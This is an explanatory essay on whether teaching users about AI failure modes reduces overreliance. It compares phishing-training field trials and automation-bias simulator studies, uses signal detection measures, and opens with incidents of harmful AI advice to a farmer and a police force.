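# Does teaching users about AI failure modes reduce overreliance?

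## What is overreliance on AI, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when the output is wrong. Researchers studied the same behaviour in people working with older kinds of automation long before chatbots existed. In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, in China's Anhui province, asked an AI app how to deal with weeds and pests in his sesame. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that the app produced a drone-spraying plan that included which herbicides to buy, and that Wu followed it exactly. By the next day, the seedlings on his 10 hectares were withering. Agricultural technicians traced the damage to fomesafen, a herbicide unsuitable for sesame, and the estimated loss was 150,000 yuan. Nobody has publicly confirmed which AI product he used, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*.

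Wu was sceptical when he first heard of the software in 2025, but over about a year he gradually came to consult it daily. He would probably have learned little from a notice saying that AI makes mistakes, because he had suspected as much from the start.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Underreliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers define overreliance differently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also include giving a system a task that it should not have. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, use the narrower sense of accepting wrong recommendations, which is easier to count. They also quote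 a stricter definition, which requires that the person would have chosen better alone. Wu's case would probably meet the stricter definition too, since weeds seldom kill a whole field overnight.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good results, whereas reliance is an act that an observer can see and record. The two often don't match. An office worker who thinks poorly of a chatbot may still paste its text into a report because the deadline is in ten minutes, and a nurse who thinks highly of it may still look up every dose. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the factors that make reliance differ from trust. So if people say in a survey after a course that they trust AI less, that doesn't show that they accept fewer wrong answers.

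There are several steps between a user's attitude to AI and what they do, and a lesson can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A person can suspect an answer and still use it without checking, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, so it is often hard to tell at which step a lesson failed.

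Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms. A radiologist may order a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it, or miss a tumour because the software marked nothing. Overreliance is the resulting error, but it can have other causes. For example, someone with no means of checking an answer may accept a wrong one without any bias.

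### Four outcomes

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user must accept or reject each one without knowing which are right.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 answers) | 76: appropriate reliance | 4: underreliance |
| AI wrong (20 answers) | 12: overreliance | 8: appropriate reliance |

This user accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 60%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) instead measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This user accepted 88 answers in total, so their false trust is 12 out of 88, or about 14%. Because the same behaviour produces both figures, comparing two studies requires checking which denominator each one uses.

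A user who rejects all 100 answers has no overreliance, but also gets no benefit from the assistant, because they have rejected the 80 right answers too. Palod and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, false trust, which would be lowest for a participant who judged every answer wrong. A fall in overreliance is therefore weak evidence that a lesson worked, unless the study also reports how often users accepted the right answers.

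### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how observers pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to pull the two things apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and later work on AI advice has followed them. Let H be the share of right answers that a user accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then:

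d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well the user tells right outputs from wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts both at the same rate. The response criterion, c, is how ready the user is to accept any output, right or wrong. The user leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting if it is positive. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), right and wrong cases each produce a spread of evidence, d′ is the distance between the two spreads, and c is where the observer has put the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.

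The user in the example has H = 0.95 and F = 0.60. Two hypothetical lessons each cut the number of wrong answers the user accepts from 12 to 5, but they have quite different effects on the rest.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 76 | 12 | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| After a lesson that adds only suspicion | 60 | 5 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
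| After a lesson that improves discrimination | 76 | 5 | 2.32 | −0.49 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | none | none |

The last row has no values because z of zero is infinite; in practice researchers apply a small correction. In a study that reported only overreliance, the two lessons would look equally effective. But the suspicious user now rejects 20 right answers, up from 4, and makes 75 correct decisions out of 100, down from 84, while the discriminating user makes 91. Evaluations of any lesson should therefore check whether it improved discrimination or only made people more suspicious.

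Suspicion can still be worthwhile. In the example, it prevents users from accepting 7 bad answers but makes them reject 16 good ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a bad answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is surely true for a farmer about to spray his entire crop, but not for someone choosing a film. But a warning that makes users suspicious in this way also makes them reject useful answers, and they lose more of these when the AI is more accurate, because more of what they reject is right.

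Real users are not always too trusting, either. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on subjects such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's first judgment, people accepted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Under the formulas, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting both. More suspicion would have made their judgments worse. However, the figures cover only cases in which a person already had an answer, and people often ask a chatbot precisely because they don't have one.

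The distinction can also change how we interpret a published result. Palod and colleagues showed five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. They conclude that only explanations arguing both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's raw reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 68% for those who saw two-sided explanations. But both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, and their acceptance rates give a d′ of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 in each case. The groups differed mostly in their criterion, since those who saw the raw reasoning were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The greater caution of the two-sided group may be a good reason to prefer such explanations where errors have serious consequences, but the paper gives a different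 reason.

Training can run into the same problem. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes earlier lessons on the flaws of AI-made images, which helped people spot fakes but often made them doubt genuine photographs too. The paper's own short, expert-led lesson for intelligence analysts improved their accuracy on genuine photographs, so it is at least possible to teach better discrimination.

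### Measuring reliance on chatbots

Most of these measures come from experiments in which a person receives a single piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. The simplest measure counts how often the person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but this includes answers the person would have given anyway. To exclude these, some researchers record the person's answer before showing the AI's, then count how often people switch. For numerical estimates they use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a fraction of the gap between it and their first guess. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

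Overreliance is harder to measure with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an answer can be partly right, that influence builds up over many turns of conversation, and that advice about a career or a marriage has no answer key. In such cases, they propose judging reliance by its outcome, meaning whether the person got what they wanted. The outcome was clear in a day with Wu's sesame, but it might take years to see with career advice.

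A more practical solution is to plant errors in a chatbot's answers and count how many end up in users' finished work. Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a chatbot primed with plausible false details, 11 for a summary of a scientific article and 20 for a task about a trip to Copenhagen. A third task, ranking survival gear, instead compared scores with and without the chatbot. The researchers also logged mouse and keyboard activity, and found that participants who overrelied heavily in the trip task tended to paste in long passages without editing them. The method is close to real use, but the score for the two tasks with planted details covers only wrong content, so a participant who ignored the chatbot altogether could get a perfect one.

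Accident reports have this defect in a stronger form. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave a safety committee a report on Maccabi Tel Aviv's football supporters that cited a match against West Ham which never took place. An interviewee quoted in Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, said the error came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable later admitted this to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. Nobody knows how many right answers the force had taken from Copilot before that, or how many wrong ones its officers had caught. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reported AI incidents for signs of overreliance and found that the number with such signs grew as AI spread. Such a count shows that overreliance exists, but it fills only one of the four cells,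 wrong answers that users accepted, so it doesn't measure how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Four kinds of teaching

"Teaching users about AI failures" can mean at least four different things. The least detailed is a general warning that the system can make mistakes, without saying where. Because the warning applies equally to every answer, it doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. It can make users more suspicious, but it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones only if it prompts them to check.

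Lessons on how AI works and fails go further. They might explain that a chatbot composes likely text and can invent a source, or that it tends to agree with a mistaken user. Most AI literacy courses center on these lessons, which apply to many systems. Lessons on one system's failure patterns are narrower. They name groups of tasks that the system often gets wrong. If someone had told Wu that his app often mixed up which herbicides suit which crops, he would have known which line of the plan to show to an expert. Someone has to find these patterns before they can be taught, and an update to the system can make them obsolete.

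The last method is practice on seeded errors with feedback. Learners review realistic AI outputs, some containing planted mistakes, and then find out which mistakes they missed and which sound answers they wrongly rejected. Feedback on wrongly rejected answers is easy to leave out, but without it the exercise may reward learners for distrusting every output. A course can combine several of these methods, which makes it harder to tell what produced any effect.

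Phishing training is a useful comparison because, like catching a chatbot's errors, it requires ordinary users to notice something rare and plausible while they are busy with something else. A phishing email poses as a message from someone like a courier or the IT department to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. Employers have long taught staff to recognise these emails, often by sending harmless imitations and showing a lesson to those who click. Researchers have tested this training on tens of thousands of people in their actual jobs, whereas the chatbot experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues had 77 and 125 participants. Phishing studies also have the same measurement problem, since a low click rate could mean that employees recognise phishing or that they delete every email from outside the company.

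## How well does phishing-awareness training work?

Phishing-awareness training improves people's scores on security quizzes far more than it changes how they handle email. In the large trials that compared trained with untrained employees, the effect of training on the share who fell for a simulated attack ranged from an increase of one percentage point to a decrease of two or three. Using a more convincing email raised that share by almost 30 points.

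Employers mostly rely on two methods. One is an annual awareness course of online videos and quizzes that every employee must complete. The other is embedded phishing training, in which anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing email immediately sees a lesson, on the theory that people learn best right after an error. Employees who don't click see no lesson. According to *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), the US health department recommends both methods to medium-sized and large healthcare organisations.

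### Quiz scores and behaviour

Early studies had encouraging results, but they mostly tested volunteers, often students, soon after a lesson lasting several minutes. People who played Anti-Phishing Phil, a 2007 computer game, for 15 minutes got better at spotting fraudulent websites, but the researchers tested them straight away, as Bender, Horn and colleagues point out in *Phishing feedback* (2024). Researchers still use this format. For *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), 36 students spent 30 minutes with one of two training tools, 15 others had no training, and all 51 then answered 25 multiple-choice questions. Volunteers in such a study know that the subject is phishing and have nothing more urgent to do, unlike a busy employee reading work email.

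*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies and measured the effects of training on knowledge and behaviour separately. The effect on knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes was 1.02 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. The effect on behaviour was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval runs from slight harm to a large benefit, so the effect on behaviour is uncertain, though probably smaller than the effect on knowledge. The paper's conclusion that current training is clearly unable to change behaviour therefore goes too far.

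According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, some of the 33 behaviour studies counted clicks, while others asked people to report their own habits. No teaching method did significantly better than another. The literature search ended in August 2023, before most of the large workplace trials came out.

Companies that sell training report much bigger effects. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* cites the vendor KnowBe4, which estimates that about a third of employees are likely to fall for an attack before training and 19% after three months of it. These figures don't include a comparison with untrained staff over the same period. That comparison matters because click rates depend heavily on which email the employer sends, so they can halve or double for reasons unrelated to training.

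### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho and colleagues measured the size of this effect. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. It used ten different emails, each with its own lure (the story meant to get a click), such as a password reset or a parking ticket.

The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. Any click on the link counted as a failure. Employees who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the control group and a lesson if they were in one of the other four. Two of those groups got general advice, and the other two got a lesson about the specific email that had fooled them. For each type of lesson, one group got a page to read and the other got a set of questions to work through.

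Averaged over the ten lures, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups failed, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. In a model that adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, training cut the odds of a failure by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, especially compared with the differences between lures.

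| Lure | Control group | Four trained groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Across all groups, failure rates ranged from 1.8% for the password reset email to 30.8% for the vacation policy email. Rates differed fourfold even between two emails about staff benefits, the vacation policy email and one about open enrolment, which 7.6% of recipients clicked on. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by 94% even if staff had learned nothing.

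The 1.7-point figure reflects what an employer gets from running the programme. The effect on someone who actually reads a lesson could be larger. Only people who click receive embedded training, and about 10% of employees clicked in a typical month, so many members of the "trained" groups had seen no lesson by the time they met the next lure.

Employees completed only 24% of training sessions. Over half of sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees closed the page at once in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format. They completed first sessions about as rarely as later ones (23% and 24%), so fatigue from repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate.

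Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who got the same kind of lesson and didn't finish it. This may be a selection effect, since conscientious people are probably more likely both to finish a lesson and to read their email carefully. But people who finished a static page did no better than those who abandoned it, which Ho and colleagues offer as a reason to think the interactive lesson itself helped. This is suggestive at best, because employees could finish a static page by clicking a button at the bottom, while the interactive lesson required an answer to every question and so would have filtered out more careless people. The researchers leave the question open.

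The trial also found that most employees eventually clicked. Only 9.7% did so in the first month, but by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the previous seven emails. Embedded training reaches people only after they fail, so it initially skipped many employees who would later click.

The annual course did no better. Every employee had to take it, so there was no untrained group, but people took it at different times of year. If it taught something useful that faded, those who had just taken it should have clicked less, but they didn't. For each additional 30 days since the course, the odds of failing changed by a factor of 0.998, which is not significant and, if anything, favours people who took it long ago. This test could not detect a benefit that never faded, but such a benefit would be surprising, given how quickly people forget such material.

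### The ETH Zurich trials

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study by researchers at ETH Zurich, found that employees assigned to training fell for simulated phishing more often than those who weren't. A large company in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a training page when they failed, and the other half saw none. The half assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. They also took the next, dangerous step, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). The difference in clicks is a little under one percentage point of the emails sent.

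A specialist firm had designed the page according to published guidelines, so poor material is not an obvious explanation. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and not all of them remembered the page.

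Records from an American university are consistent with this but don't confirm it. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 staff. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked also saw a page, so the data can't show whether the page did harm or merely failed to help. The effect seemed to depend on the page's design. The increase largely disappeared with pages that appealed to emotion or told people how to report an email, and it grew slightly with pages that marked the warning signs in the email itself.

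*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a later trial, tried to find out which part of embedded training makes it effective. A training page teaches people about phishing, reminds them that it exists, and shows them that someone has noticed their mistake. A Swiss company sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Depending on their group, employees who entered their login details got a training page, a deterrent email, both, or neither. The deterrent email arrived the next morning, copied to the employee's manager. It warned that another failure would mean compulsory training, but gave no advice on how to recognise phishing.

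The deterrent worked at least as well as the training page. Among people who had entered their details at least once, 7.9% of the control group (ten people) did so all three times, compared with 0.7% (one person) of those who saw only the training page and 1.5% (two people) of those who got only the deterrent. These counts are too small to rank the two treatments reliably. The deterrent also reduced repeat clicks, while the training page had no significant effect on them. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit of embedded training comes from the periodic reminder, and that its content adds nothing. The claim about the reminder is less well supported than the claim about content, because they never tested a plain reminder. The deterrent was an email copied to the person's boss, so it was also a threat.

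Their interviews support the view that content matters little. Of the 25 employees they interviewed, 20 had failed at least two of the three tests, and almost none of those 20 had gone through the page. Some lacked time, and others closed it as soon as they realised the email had been a test. One of the few who did read it had fallen for all three emails, but recited the usual signs of phishing and called them rules that everybody knows.

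In one group, the company made employees who had failed twice complete the lesson. They did no better afterwards than similar people in other groups, but there were only about 20 of them, which is far too few to settle whether compulsory training works.

### Training against lures of different difficulty

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested compulsory training on a larger scale. At an American financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails, and 462 had no training until the trial was over. Each then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Security staff had graded the emails with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Phish Scale, which rates an email as harder to detect if it has few visible flaws and its story fits the recipient's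 work.

The difficulty grades predicted click rates well, which were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training made no significant difference, with 10.5% of trained employees clicking and 9.8% of untrained ones. The practice exercises did not help significantly either.

The title overstates what this comparison shows. The control group had only 462 people, so chance alone could easily move its click rate by almost three percentage points in either direction. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a benefit as large as the one Ho and colleagues found. It rules out improvements close to the size that vendors advertise.

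Rozema and Davis also report a sign that training reduced clicks on hard emails by nine or ten points more than on easy ones. This would be important if it held up, because hard emails do the most damage. But probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, and the Californian data don't show the same pattern. There, training made the largest proportional difference on the login-account email, one of the two easiest, and almost no difference on the vacation-policy email, the hardest. It therefore seems unclear which phishing emails training helps with.

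### More favourable field evidence

The best evidence in favour of training comes from Bender and colleagues, who had a proper control group. They sent two simulated phishing emails, two weeks apart, to about 11,000 employees of an American health company. A random half of those who fell for the first email immediately saw a message that told them so and gave advice. Of these, 40% fell for the second email, compared with 50% of those who received no feedback.

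The company also gave feedback to employees who had neither clicked on the first email nor reported it, a group that other programmes leave out. A week later, it sent them a message congratulating them on not clicking and asking them to report such emails in future. In this group, feedback cut the share who fell for the second email from 22% to 20% and raised the share who reported it from 7% to 10%.

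The ten-point drop isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 points in California, because it applies only to people who fell for the first email, about 9% of the sample. Weighting each group by its size gives a reduction of roughly 2.5 percentage points across the whole workforce, most of it from a small improvement among the 80% or so who had ignored the first email. The two trials therefore agree fairly well. A programme of this kind prevents a few failures per hundred employees, at least for a short while. Bender and colleagues tested people only once, so they can't say whether the improvement lasted.

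Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company for a year. Anyone who failed a simulated phishing test had to complete a short course before going back to work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year. But the study had no untrained group, and the emails changed from month to month. The most successful of the 31 templates fooled 36% of recipients and several fooled fewer than 1%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the decline.

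During hiring periods, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, which is some evidence for the programme. Training may have made the other employees more careful, but longer-serving staff also know better what a normal company email looks like, and they may have learned to recognise the tests. Tóth and colleagues also argue that immediate feedback explains why about 70% of people who failed once never failed again. That argument is weaker, because 69% of those who clicked at all in the first ETH Zurich trial clicked only once, and half the participants in that trial had no training.

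*Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) also recommends training, based on three simulated phishing emails sent to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. Ho and colleagues object that this study had no true control group either.

### How long the effect lasts

Knowledge about phishing fades within months. In the studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, quiz scores had fallen back to pre-training levels four to five months after a course, and in one case after one month. The effect on behaviour over time is harder to determine because the trials tested people at different intervals after training.

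| Trial | Untrained control group | Time between lesson and next test | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Yes | One to two weeks | About 2.5 points fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Two weeks or more | Fewer repeat failures, but no better than a deterrent |
| Ho and colleagues | Yes | About a month or more | 1.7 points fewer failures |
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | About two months on average | Just under 1 point more clicks |
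| Rozema and Davis | Yes, but small | Up to three months | No significant difference |
| Tóth and colleagues | No | About a month or more | Failure rate halved, cause unclear |

Among the trials with control groups, the benefit shrinks as more time passes after training. Lain and colleagues noticed the same tendency in 2024 and suggested that employees become less alert over time. This pattern is plausible but rests on five trials that also differ in their lessons, lures and staff. Two other results fit it less well. The Californian employees who had taken the annual course in the past month clicked as often as those who were overdue for it, and Hillman and colleagues found that the timing of training before a simulated email made no significant difference. If alertness does fade within weeks, an annual course is far too infrequent to maintain it.

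### Email warnings and reports from staff

The first ETH Zurich trial also tested email warnings, which were much more effective than training. For some employees, the company put a notice at the top of the simulated phishing emails, advising them to be careful because the email looked suspicious. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times. An equally large group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and a third group, whose warning listed the reasons for suspicion, clicked 1,289 times. Warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, and the longer version was not significantly better than the short one.

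These warnings worked under ideal conditions, because the company attached them only to fake emails. A real filter would also flag some genuine ones, and people would probably learn to pay less attention. Still, a warning on a particular email shows the reader which email to suspect, which general advice cannot do. In an experiment described by Bender and colleagues, Junger and colleagues gave Dutch shoppers a leaflet headed "Beware of Phishing!" and then asked for their email address and part of their bank account number. The leaflet had no effect on how many people disclosed these details. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is more like the leaflet than the email warning.

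Employees were also useful as a group. The company had added a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a firm, at least one would probably report it within five minutes, early enough to warn many of the others. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, the first report came before the first click for 9 of 17 emails. This defence can work even when only a few people are alert. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because often only one person reads a wrong answer.

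### False alarms

Reports from staff include many false alarms. Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of reports at 68% in the 2021 paper, but this figure appears to count the simulated emails, which were phishing by design. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and another 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. The reports created little work for the company, because software sorted most of them and the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day.

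A bigger gap in the evidence is that none of these trials reports whether trained employees also ignored more genuine emails. They all count how often employees fell for fake ones, so an employee who also stopped opening real messages about the vacation policy would have counted as a success. Without that information, it's impossible to calculate sensitivity, or to tell whether the small benefits that Ho and Bender and their colleagues found came from better recognition or only from more suspicion. One hint that it was suspicion is that the deterrent in the 2024 trial worked as well as a lesson, though it contained no information about how to tell fake emails from genuine ones.

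## What did earlier research on automation bias find about training?

Teaching people about automation bias made them follow an aid's wrong advice less often, but it didn't help them notice problems the aid had missed. Practice with an aid that failed could have a larger effect, though apparently only against the kind of failure people had experienced. Most of this evidence comes from small experiments in which students used flight and process-control simulators, conducted long before chatbots existed.

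Deciding when to trust an automated aid differs from spotting phishing because the aid is usually right, so people who ignore it lose real help. An employee loses little by ignoring most emails from strangers.

### Commission and omission errors

Researchers divide automation bias into commission errors (following an aid's wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem the aid didn't flag).

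In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured how often people make each error. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

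Even so, the students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was about 81%.

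Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. They gave their estimates after the flights, though, and those who caught more of the aid's mistakes would naturally have thought it made more, so the finding doesn't show that teaching people a system's error rate would help.

Despite these errors, students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

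### Instruction, a second crew member and accountability

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another was told that they had to. A third group was taught about automation bias, including the two errors and how to avoid them, and was also told to check every instruction. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

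Only the lesson on automation bias significantly reduced commission errors. Crews who had the lesson followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could check and 3.31 for crews told they must. That was about a third fewer than the crews told they could check, but still 43% of the wrong instructions. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the remedies significantly reduced them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in 2000.

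The difference is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid misses an event, they have to be watching the gauges already, and nothing on the screen reminds them of the lesson. The "Verify" prompt appeared at the right moment, but like a general warning, it accompanied every instruction, right or wrong.

Having a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error. Co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but they also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties. A second person with more time might have caught more errors.

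Like the phishing trials, these results cover only the failures, so the lesson may simply have made crews more reluctant to follow any instruction.

In another experiment, Skitka asked why people make commission errors. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to the other. The researchers stated how reliable each source was and varied these figures across 18 versions of the scenario. Students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing what they saw. If that is right, training should focus on getting people to look. But the students had both sources in front of them and nothing else to do, so the experiment can't show how people weigh conflicting evidence when they are busy.

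Making people accountable had mixed results. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which users describe their own checking.

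According to *Check the box!* (2023), another flight-simulator study found that responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions could reduce automation bias. In the 2023 paper's own experiment, on AI software for selecting job applicants, telling people about errors in the system made them check more, but telling them about their responsibility did not.

### Practising with an aid that fails

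Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared a warning with direct experience of failure. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone learned that the aid could fail, but only one group encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

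It is less clear whether trained participants also followed fewer wrong diagnoses. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that when the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants accepted it. That is only five people, too few to show whether training reduced this error. Most of them had checked too little, so better checking should help, but the experiment is much stronger evidence about how training affects checking than about how it affects acceptance of wrong diagnoses.

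*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a companion experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. This time the failures in training were missed alarms, with the aid giving one group no alarm during two of ten faults. It worked perfectly for the other group. Both groups were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

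| Outcome after training | Warned only | Warned and exposed to missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault that the aid didn't report | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second such fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

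The warning did little to prepare people for the first missed alarm, but after that failure the warned group did almost as well as the group exposed to failures in training. They seem to have learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. With exposure in training, people can learn this before a failure does any damage.

However, students who had experienced missed alarms in training were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis. In the earlier experiment, experiencing wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but not watch more closely for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each function of an aid separately, so training should include failures of all its main functions. With only about a dozen people in each group, small effects on the function whose failures people hadn't experienced could easily have gone undetected.

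Training can't fully explain why the two experiments had such different rates of people accepting the wrong diagnosis. Even if all five people who accepted it in the first experiment were in the warned group, and that group had 12 members, the rate would be 42%, far below the 74% in the second. The simulations were very similar, so the gap is a reason not to treat any of these percentages as typical.

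In the second experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it. That is only three or four people, but it suggests that commission errors don't come solely from a failure to look. Manzey and colleagues later concluded that people may also see contradictory information and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Training that only gets people to open the right page or look at the right gauge would not prevent those errors.

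### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Seeing an aid fail can also make people trust it too little. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, asked students to decide whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. Once students had seen the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

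Lessons on how AI works could have the same effect. A user who learns why a chatbot invents sources may find its mistakes less alarming and become more willing to use its answers. That would help someone who had given up on a good system after one error, but harm someone who already relied on it too much. The explanation in the experiment gave a reason for the aid's errors but did not show students how to recognise them.

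### What the reviews concluded

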